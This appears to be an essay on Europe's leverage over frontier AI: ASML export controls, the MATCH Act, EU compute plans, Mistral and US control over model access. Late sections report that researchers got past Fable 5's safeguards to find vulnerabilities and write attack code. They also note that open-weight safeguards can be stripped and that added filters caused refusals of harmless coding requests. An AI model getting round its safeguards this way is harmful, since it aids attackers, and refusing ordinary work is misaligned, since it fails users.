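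They conclude that these controls significantly slowed Chinese progress in advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chip maker, now uses multi-patterning on DUV machines to make "7-nanometre" chips and possibly the next generation, "5-nanometre" (the names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip). Huawei reportedly made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, whereas Chinese companies imported roughly a million American ones in 2024. If the assumptions above are about right, one EUV machine could print more than six times Huawei's output, though Huawei would still need the rest of a modern factory.

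It's hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from Dutch policy, because the United States has also barred its own companies from selling China many of the other tools that a chip factory needs. The effect on AI models has been much smaller than the effect on chips, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. One reason is that Chinese developers could buy American chips. The Trump administration has argued internally over sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, and each one it allows makes up for one that China couldn't produce.

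China is also trying to build its own machines. Negele and colleagues name SiCarrier as the main company working on EUV, under the code name "Mount Everest". Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. SMIC has been testing a DUV machine from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng. Chinese companies are at or near the frontier in some other chip-making tools, such as those for etching, but ChinaTalk judged in 2026 that they had no good substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

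### The fight over servicing

The biggest remaining gap between American and Dutch policy is servicing. The US bars its toolmakers from servicing machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while the Netherlands lets ASML do so, even for machines it could no longer sell to those factories.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is a bill that would close this gap. Allies that make chip tools would have 150 days to match American controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself and refuse licences for servicing. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, the bill would cut off every factory run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei.

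The United States can attempt this because of its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology. ASML's machines and almost all advanced chips contain such technology. The bill would go further and cover any foreign item with any American content. A company that ignored the rule could face fines or lose access to American technology, which ASML can't do without.

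FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up the development of Chinese rivals (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

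The Dutch government objects to the US export control bill mainly on principle. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In June the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, partly to persuade Congress that it was reliable enough to make new controls unnecessary. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

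The bill had not passed by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, expected a vote before the end of the month. But the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego has said the proposal is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

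For now, Dutch independence affects AI by giving China more chips, because ASML keeps machines running there that might break down if American rules applied. If the bill passes and ASML complies, that difference will disappear, and the US government will in effect decide what ASML can do in China.

### Why this might be Europe's strongest lever

The argument that lithography gives Europe influence over AI starts with the lack of substitutes for ASML's EUV machines, which almost every advanced AI chip depends on. A chip maker that loses access to ASML has no other supplier, while an AI developer that dislikes EU law can delay a product in Europe and sell it elsewhere. The Dutch government can also act through licences it already issues, without waiting for a new EU law or evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

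A rough calculation shows how much a complete halt in the growth of compute might matter. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times as useful each year, according to Negele and colleagues. Together these give a 15-fold yearly increase in "effective" compute. With no growth in compute, only the threefold increase from algorithms would remain, and progress that used to take one year would take about two and a half:

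log 15 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5

The slowdown could be larger, since researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, or smaller if AI systems get good at finding those algorithms with little compute. A delay of that size would give regulators and safety researchers far more time than any power in the AI Act. But Europe couldn't cause it quickly, because developers would keep getting chips made on existing machines and could devote more of them to training.

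Negele and colleagues consider lithography one of Europe's two main strategic assets but think it gives Europe only limited influence in practice. How much each of their reasons matters depends on whom Europe is trying to influence.

### Using it against China

Europe has already used its control over chip-making machines against China, and could go further by ending servicing or blocking more sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. That would probably reduce the number of AI chips China can make over the next few years. It would not stop Chinese developers from using the chips they have, buying American ones or renting compute abroad.

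China could also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers soon began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia's chips are far less advanced than those made with ASML's best machines, but Europe couldn't replace them in time.

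Stricter controls also give Chinese factories more reason to buy Chinese machines. How strong this objection is remains disputed, because China already spends heavily on self-sufficiency and may not be able to go much faster. Still, a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with a worse local machine. If it can't buy from ASML, the local company gains a customer and experience of real production.

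Even if controls work, they may not reduce existential risk. A larger American lead could give American developers time to be careful, but they might use it to move faster, and China may be less willing to agree to limits if its leaders feel shut out. Europe also changes the outcome less than it appears to, because the Dutch imposed the main controls at the Americans' request, and the United States might have tried to impose them even if the Dutch had refused.

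### Using it against the United States

In theory, the Netherlands could delay deliveries of chip-making machines to TSMC or refuse to service the ones TSMC already has, which would reduce the supply of chips to American AI companies. Negele and colleagues mention this as an extreme scenario and don't recommend it.

The United States could respond through ASML itself. Cymer, in California, makes light sources for ASML's machines, and ASML employs many other people in the United States. If Washington cut off this technology, ASML might be unable to build or repair the machines that Europe was trying to bargain with. Europe also relies on the United States for military protection, cloud computing and energy, so the American government could respond in those areas too.

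A refusal would also hurt almost everyone else. TSMC makes chips for European companies too, and Taiwan would be harmed by a dispute it had no part in. A threat isn't very believable when carrying it out would do so much damage to the country making it, except perhaps as a response to something equally extreme, such as an American decision to cut Europe off from advanced AI.

European governments would also have to agree among themselves. The EU can't order the Netherlands to refuse ASML an export licence. Germany could put pressure on ASML through Zeiss and Trumpf, so a few governments could act without all 27. But national control has a poor record even under common rules. Negele and colleagues cite the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which banned tools still received export licences. Europe's control over lithography is therefore close to useless as a way to make American developers slow down.

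### Using it to enforce an agreed limit

The prospects are better if the United States and China both want a limit on compute and need a way to check it. Advanced chip factories are easier to monitor than training runs because they are huge, few in number and full of machines that ASML delivered. ASML also has engineers in many of these factories. With access to the machines' records, inspectors could estimate the most AI chips a factory might have made and compare that with the number data centres declared.

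The records would have to be very complete. If one EUV machine can do the printing for 1.3 million AI chips a year, a month of unexplained use could mean more than 100,000 undeclared chips. Inspectors would also have to know which wafers became AI chips and which became phone processors, and they can't learn that from ASML's records.

European governments could also help enforce the limit. The parties could agree in advance that a country that broke it would lose access to new machines and servicing. Washington would then have no reason to use its Foreign Direct Product Rule against ASML for enforcing the agreement, and Beijing would have accepted the penalty before it applied. A country could still cheat with chips it already had, so the agreement would need a separate count of those. The parties would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three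 times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

China might not trust ASML, because the company has to follow American export rules. China could also make chips outside the system with DUV machines that it services itself, or eventually with its own EUV machines. ASML can help verify a limit only while countries need its machines, so if European controls push China to replace them sooner, Europe will have less to offer when the two governments are ready to agree.

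## Whether Europe can build frontier AI of its own

European governments can influence who gets advanced chips, but American and Chinese companies decide what to train on them. A European company with equally good models would make some of those decisions. People usually call for European AI because they want economic growth or fear relying on foreign suppliers. Those may be good reasons to fund it, but they don't show that European models would change how transformative AI turns out.

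### How AI at home could give Europe influence

A frontier AI company in Europe would give the EU more influence, most simply through the law. The EU has trouble regulating a model that a Californian company trains for its own use and never sells in Europe. If the company's staff and data centres were in France, inspectors could visit them and a court could stop a training run. The EU might first have to amend the AI Act to make clear that it covers models nobody sells, but it wouldn't need help from the US government.

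A European developer could also affect how long the leading companies spend on safety work. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of everyone else. It can spend up to three months on extra safety work and still be first. If its nearest rival were European, and EU law required that rival to do the same safety work, the American company could take longer and still be first. But this works only if the European company is the nearest rival, and several American and Chinese companies are currently ahead of any European one.

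A company further behind might still matter in negotiations. If the leaders agreed to pause for a year, any company less than a year behind could overtake them, so they would want those companies in the agreement too. A European developer nine months behind would therefore have a claim to take part, even though the leaders in California would not delay an ordinary launch because of it.

Compute could give Europe influence even without a leading developer, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to the fictional scenario about Europe's decline. A company or country would hesitate to cut off a continent that held half of the world's compute, because the continent could run other models and whoever cut it off would lose a huge amount of business. It's much less clear that a share of 5% or 15% would have the same effect.

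### The gap in each input

In December 2025, Negele and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's AI compute at nearly 5%, against about 75% for the United States and 14% for China. These figures are rough, because the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20% of AI supercomputers and counts too many government machines relative to private ones.

The table replaces their figures with newer ones where these exist. The compute row comes from Europe 2031, which counts Norway and Britain as part of Europe, so the EU's own share may be below 5%.

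| Input | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, measured by power use, 2026 | About 5% | At most 84% | About 11% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 7% of the US amount | 100% | 4% of the US amount |
| How far the best models lag, late 2025 | 6–12 months | Leader | 3–6 months |
| Where top AI researchers work, 2022 | 8%, plus 8% in Britain | More than half | 12% |

China's share of compute falls to about 5% when measured by chip performance instead of power use, because Chinese chips are less efficient. On that measure, Europe may host as much AI compute as China, yet Chinese developers build better models. One likely reason is that American cloud companies dominate the European market for AI compute, so much of the hardware in Europe runs American models for European customers. More data centres alone wouldn't give Europe a frontier developer.

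Money is a bigger obstacle. Negele and colleagues found that EU start-ups received only about 6% of the world's AI start-up funding in the first half of 2024, and the 2025 investment figures don't suggest much improvement. The cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so the largest runs should cost more than $1 billion by 2027. European pension funds could supply some of this money, but they are small and cautious. *AI Preparedness*, by CFG, the think tank that co-published Negele and colleagues' report, notes that EU pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, while American ones put in 1.9%.

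Industrial users in the EU paid 158% more for electricity than American ones in 2023, but that difference would raise the total yearly cost of a large AI site by only about a fifth. A site with 100,000 AI chips might draw 200 megawatts, including cooling. Its power would cost about €140 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American price, and about €360 million at the European price. The Commission expects such a site to need an investment of at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). That's up to €1 billion a year before electricity, if the equipment lasts five years.

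Permit delays may be a bigger obstacle than prices. Approval for a new data centre in Europe takes 48 months on average, so a company that applied today would start building at the end of 2030.

Europe trains many good AI researchers but loses a lot of them to the United States. For the most advanced engineering jobs, the EU has fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies. Its experts are also scattered, with only Amsterdam, Berlin and Paris among the world's top 25 AI hubs. American politics might help Europe recruit, since 75% of the American scientists who responded to a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature* were thinking about moving abroad. But the poll covered scientists in general, few of whom know how to train a frontier model.

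Negele and colleagues expect the capability gap to widen because the leading companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. A company six months behind therefore does its research with weaker tools.

### How close Mistral is

Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026. It has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 38. It was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but it scored below open models from four Chinese companies, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

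The company's own comparisons are more flattering. Mistral and the data company Surge AI asked professional annotators to rate code from five models without telling them which model had written it. Large 4 scored 3.74 out of 5, ahead of three Chinese models and behind Claude Opus 5, which scored 4.22. Anthropic had replaced Opus 5 with a newer version by then. Large 4 also got the highest score, 82%, on a test of reproducing and then fixing a real software vulnerability. But several leading American models scored close to zero because they refused to do it, so the ranking partly measures what each developer allows its models to do.

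The older estimate that Mistral is 6 to 12 months behind the frontier still seems about right. Open models in general are now three to four months behind on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Frederike Kaltheuner cites in an essay on her Substack. Mistral is probably further behind than that, since several Chinese open models beat its Large 4.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, adds that this took roughly two months. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved a third of that in practice, the total was about

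3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Europe's best model is probably just above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and its training used about a sixth of the compute at which the American state laws begin to apply.

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It was the largest equity round a European technology company had ever raised. Samsung led it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, lists the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund among the co-leaders. The money would pay for two or three training runs at the prices expected for 2027, if Mistral spent it on nothing else. Judging by the 2025 figures, Mistral can't rely on revenue to make up the difference. It expected to earn about $60 million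 that year, when OpenAI was already earning at an annual rate of $10 billion.

Mistral could still affect frontier AI without catching up. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. The Commission has a similar worry. It will hesitate to take an American model off the market if European banks and hospitals have nothing else to use, and a substitute six or nine months behind would be good enough for most of them. By providing that substitute, a European developer would make the EU's legal threats more believable, which may be the most useful thing it can do for safety over the next few years.

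### What the EU is planning to build

In February 2025, the Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Private companies had promised most of this money, and would presumably have invested some of it anyway. The plan set aside €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models.

Bidding for the gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026 and covers up to seven sites. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts each at 100,000 or more advanced chips. A site of that size could repeat the training of Large 4 in less than two and a half days if it used all its chips as efficiently as Mistral did. The tender requires three of the sites to reach four times the capacity of Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory", a smaller public facility, and the other four to reach three times its capacity.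 If four times means 100,000 chips, the seven sites together would have at least 600,000.

The funding is less certain than the plan. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the EU offers up to €500 million for each smaller site and €1 billion for each larger one. Member states match this, bringing the public total to €10 billion, and private investors are supposed to add another €20 billion. But Stan reports that only about €1 billion is committed, equal to the EU's share of the first phase. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, says in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that most of the public money has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

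Private consortia will run the sites, and the EU will be their first big customer, using public money to buy computing time. Researchers, public authorities and small companies will all want some of that time, so a frontier developer may not get the tens of thousands of chips it needs for months without interruption. The EU's earlier Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered its winner up to 2.5% of the supercomputing body's capacity for a year, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February.

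The programme is also running late. Bids were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, because some governments hadn't finished approving their contributions. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have announced a joint bid, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). The sites should be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), but the smaller ones will probably miss that date, since they have up to 18 months to open after the contracts are signed. The gigafactories' chips will come mainly from American companies, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

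The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, is broader. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits. The Commission expects this to take €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors (this is a different €200 billion from InvestAI's). Daan Juijn, a co-author of *Europe 2031*, says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that the big American cloud companies are spending the same amount on AI data centres in a single quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spend about €2.2 billion a day:

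| European spending | Amount | Time the American companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's 2026 funding round | €3 billion | 33 hours |
| All the gigafactories | €30 billion | 2 weeks |
| New EU data centres until 2036 | €200 billion | 3 months |

The American figure covers data centres worldwide, including some in Europe, and Juijn is arguing for more European investment. But even if the true figure is half of his, the Americans would match the whole gigafactory programme in four weeks.

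Some researchers would rather pool Europe's resources in a single public laboratory. They call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. In CFG's version, the laboratory would have enough compute to train its own frontier models. It would also do safety research and bring in partners such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. CFG lists it as a long-term project that depends on other reforms, including zones where data centres get permits quickly.

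A single laboratory would avoid spreading compute thinly over many users. But the comparison with CERN makes the idea look more promising than it is, because no company competes with CERN to find new particles. A public AI laboratory would have to recruit against companies that pay far more, and it would start even further behind if its members argued for two years about where to put it.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

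In *Europe 2031*, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) assume that Europe won't build the best models. Juijn says Europe should assume that "by default, we have lost that competition". Their story, which they describe as imagination and not prediction, follows a Commission official who can't get her bosses to take AI seriously. The United States comes to dominate AI for office work, and China dominates robots. When compute runs short in 2029, Washington halves the amount Europe can use to run AI models. American companies buy European car factories and convert them to make robots, many people lose their jobs, and the eurozone falls into another crisis.

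The main proposed remedy is to put 15% of the world's AI compute in Europe by 2031. American cloud companies would build much of it, in return for a guarantee that Europe keeps access to frontier models. The EU's larger members would also bargain alongside countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

The forecast behind the 15% target starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the world's AI compute will draw 300 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Europe 2031 extends that estimate to 373 GW in 2031. Its appendix checks this against the number of chips the world's EUV machines could make by then. If half of their output went to AI, that would be enough for 390 to 430 GW, so the forecast is possible but leaves little room for other bottlenecks.

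Europe will have about 2.3 GW at the end of 2026, and projects that companies and governments have announced would bring it to about 17.5 GW in 2031. Despite this nearly eightfold increase, Europe's share of the world total would still be slightly below 5%, because other regions are building too. The gigafactories' 600,000 chips would draw perhaps 1.2 GW, or 0.3% of the 2031 world total.

Reaching 15% of the world total would take about 56 GW, which is 38 GW more than Europe would have with everything already announced. The extra 38 GW would cost between €770 billion and €960 billion at the gigafactories' expected cost. Kaltheuner calculates that the full 56 GW would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. If AI investment collapses, as she thinks it might, the world total will be lower and 15% will be cheaper to reach, but Europe will have less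 reason to want it.

One of Juijn's arguments for the target concerns safety as well as the economy. The AI Act works only if American companies want to stay in the European market, and he thinks they'll care less about that if compute becomes scarce. Normally, the hypothetical company from the earlier calculations would lose $3.75 billion a year in profit by leaving the EU. But if customers elsewhere are waiting for compute and would pay 95% of the European price, the company can sell them the capacity that Europeans were using. It would then lose only 5% of its $7.5 billion in European revenue, or $375 million, so a compute shortage could make the threat of exclusion from the EU a tenth as strong.

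### Whether the data centres would make Europe more independent

Sarah Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, argues that the *Europe 2031* story hides its assumptions. Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies how people make foreign policy with inconclusive evidence, is also frustrated by European inaction, but she thinks a gripping story can make one contested strategy look like the only option. Readers have to accept, for example, that a data centre in Europe protects Europe from American pressure even when the company that makes the models is in California, and that Europe can't do anything about the AI race itself. She suggests that in an equally plausible story, cheaper models would keep copying the frontier within months, so losing access to the very newest ones would do Europe little harm.

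A commenter defending the scenario replied that it was a fire alarm, and that nobody expects a fire alarm to be a safety report. The scenario is deliberately limited to keeping Europe able to act, because Europe can't do much about other problems without that ability. This is a fair defence of the story but a weaker one of the policy recommendations, since a government that followed them would spend hundreds of billions of euros on the basis of assumptions the story doesn't argue for.

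Kaltheuner points out that the data centres, which the authors want mainly for running models rather than training them, would mostly run American models on American companies' equipment. She compares this to building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". Washington could still order those companies to stop serving Europe. In the scenario, the American government rations Europe's compute simply because there isn't enough, and Kaltheuner sees no reason why a guarantee would hold then.

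The location of a data centre matters somewhat, because a European government could seize it or cut off its power, and an American company with a tenth of its chips in Europe would want to avoid that. But after seizing a data centre, Europe would need models to run on it. It couldn't run the American companies' closed models without their consent, so it would depend on open ones such as Mistral's or the Chinese models. In the scenario, Europe can't do this because Washington and Beijing both ban open models. Kaltheuner doubts that China would ban one of its best means of competing abroad, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. American-owned data centres would therefore protect Europe best if open models were still good, but that is also when Europe would least need the closed ones.

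She also objects that chip factories are working near capacity, so every gigawatt built in Europe is one that someone else doesn't get. The authors agree, and expect about 9 percentage points of Europe's extra share to come from the United States. Some would also come from other countries, including the middle powers Europe is supposed to be bargaining alongside. Europe would have to outbid them with tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity.

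Weiler worries that a European building programme would speed up AI progress, which matters for existential risk. A fixed supply of chips would ease that worry, because Europe would mostly be moving compute from elsewhere. But supply might not stay fixed, since higher demand encourages chip makers to build more factories. The argument would also fail if American companies had chips sitting idle for lack of electricity, because European sites could power them.

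Kaltheuner proposes instead that Europe adapt open models, train smaller ones of its own, and use public purchasing to create demand for them. This would cost much less and give Europe skills it can keep. It wouldn't give Europe a say in what the leading companies build, except indirectly, by making those companies easier to do without, as Mistral might.

### Whether another contender would make AI more dangerous

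A European company close to the frontier could make a race worse. If the leading company is six months ahead and plans to spend that time on safety, a European company that appears two months behind it takes away four of those months. A European company a year behind wouldn't shorten that lead, but it would also have little influence over what the leader does. Europe therefore can't easily gain influence over the leader this way without reducing the time the leader has for safety.

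The extra pressure might be small, because the leading American companies are already close to one another and the Chinese ones aren't far behind. A European company would also use chips that its rivals could otherwise have bought, which would slow them down slightly.

The usual reply is that a European company could build AI more safely. The EU could inspect the company at every stage, including before it sold anything. If the company reached the frontier with stricter safeguards, American companies would find it harder to claim that such safeguards are impractical. Anthropic's founders hoped for something similar when they started a safety-minded company to work at the frontier. Weiler thinks Anthropic was wrong to assume that a race was inevitable and that the best response was to win it. In Weiler's view, *Europe 2031* repeats the mistake.

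Mistral's record doesn't support the idea that a European developer would be more cautious. It has signed the Code of Practice, and it let security experts and public authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks before publishing the weights. Mistral then released a model it advertises for cybersecurity work, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards. The company argues that defenders need a model that doesn't refuse to reproduce an attack, since attackers already find ways around the refusals of closed models. That may well be right for today's models. But if a later version turned out to be able to help with a biological weapon, the AI Office could order Mistral to stop distributing it, though it could do nothing about copies already downloaded.

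European governments also have reasons to be lenient with a company they want to succeed. In late 2023, while Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were lobbying against the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with self-regulation. The Commission set up a fund that now owns part of Mistral, and its AI Office supervises the company. If Mistral were at the frontier, a strict decision against it would harm the EU's only frontier developer, a concern that would not arise with OpenAI.

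A public laboratory that kept its weights secret and sold nothing would avoid some of these problems. It could also deliberately stay behind the frontier. Researchers can do a lot of useful safety work on a model that is nine months old, and such a model gives the leading companies no reason to hurry. Much of that work doesn't require a new European model, because researchers can study open models if someone gives them enough compute.

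## How dependence on the United States limits the EU

Most of the frontier models that Europeans use come from American companies, which have to obey the US government. Europe also relies on the United States for cloud services, export sales and military protection. If the US government dislikes how the EU enforces the AI Act, it can retaliate in areas unrelated to AI, such as trade and defence.

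### How dependence becomes pressure

Suppose the Commission gives an American developer with a turnover of $50 billion the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, and the United States responds with an extra 10% tariff on EU goods. EU countries sell the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, so the tariff could add as much as €50 billion a year in duties. American importers would pay the duties, but European exporters would have to cut their prices or lose sales. Carmakers and wine growers would then complain to their governments, and the governments would take the complaints to the Commission. The Commission could end the dispute without repealing anything, by accepting vaguer promises from the developer or taking longer over the next case.

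Tariffs are the most familiar way to apply this pressure, but there are others:

| What Europe needs | What the US government could do | What it would cost Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for its goods | Raise tariffs | Higher prices |
| American AI models | Restrict who may use them | Lost sales for AI companies |
| American cloud services | Forbid companies to serve particular people or bodies | Lost sales, and customers who switch for good |
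| Military protection | Make it conditional, or hint that it might | A weaker alliance |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2%, according to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe. American sanctions can cut individuals off from such companies. After the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025, one of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, described losing his accounts with several American firms. The US government could sanction a technology regulator in much the same way, though the dispute with the court did not concern AI.

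Military protection is the hardest of the four to replace. In 2024, while running for vice-president, JD Vance suggested in a conversation about EU action against Elon Musk's platform X that American support for NATO should depend on whether Europe respected free speech. A country that borders Russia may not want to risk losing that support by backing action against X.

This kind of pressure is hard to measure because officials may give in before anyone makes a threat. European access to the strongest models is easier to follow, since much of the argument over it in 2026 was public.

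### Europe's wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic began sharing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, with selected organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the members. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time.

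No EU institution was in the group. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the Bank of England, while the European Central Bank had to warn eurozone banks without an equivalent briefing. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings. According to The Next Web, finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access.

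*Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, calls the exclusion a rational response to a decade of bad European regulation, weak European AI expertise and American distrust of allies. On this view, Anthropic had reason to keep Mythos out of Europe because putting it on the EU market would bring strict scrutiny under the AI Act.

The Act may have made Anthropic more cautious, but it probably wasn't the main reason the EU didn't get earlier access. Anthropic already sold other models in Europe and had signed the Code of Practice. In June it put a model of the same generation on general sale, which brought the scrutiny that CEPA says Anthropic wanted to avoid. Expertise seems a better explanation, since the British institute got to test the model even though it can't compel companies to cooperate. If so, hiring good evaluators might get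 the EU earlier access than another legal power would.

The Commission tried to use its legal powers as a threat. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office could enforce the Act in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Commission officials also travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing.

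The EU therefore got a promise two months before it could have enforced one. The approaching deadline and the public complaints may have helped, but Anthropic was expanding the programme anyway. CPO Magazine reports that ENISA was one of about 150 organisations in some 15 countries that Anthropic added on 2 June, so its admission was not necessarily a concession to the EU.

### The American order of 12 June

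On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

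The order does not seem to have been a response to EU regulation, and the Commission's enforcement powers were still seven weeks away. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same.

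This makes the order poor evidence of how the US government would react to a fine or a recall, but much better evidence of what it can do. Within hours of receiving a letter, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all of Europe, and no European government had a say. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but was complying.

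The EU's public response was mild. The Commission said that such controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). They were discriminatory in practice, at least for cyber defence. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview version of Mythos while ENISA was cut off.

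The damage to ordinary European users was limited. Anthropic's older models still worked, and rival companies kept selling comparable ones, as The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) points out. An order covering every American frontier model would do more damage, but Europe has not experienced one. The US government can also sometimes restrict access without an order. That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to.

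### How access came back

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on procedures for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

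Europe regained access to Fable 5 because Anthropic sells worldwide and wanted its customers back. There is no public sign that European diplomacy shortened the ban. The EU wasn't a party to the settlement either, although the settlement affects models that Europeans use. Anthropic promised the US government early access to some future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

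In under three weeks, the US government had also got a company to change a frontier model's safeguards, which the AI Office has not done with any company, as far as is publicly known. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned with this filter, so Europeans got it too, along with more refusals of harmless coding requests. The EU hopes to influence the world's models through access to its market, but the US government changed this one through its authority over the company, without needing a law written for AI.

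Some European lawmakers concluded that the United States has a "kill switch" and that Europe needs its own AI. The claim about a kill switch is fair for the closed models that American companies run on their own computers. But European governments would find it hard to build their own AI, because Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

### Testing begins in September

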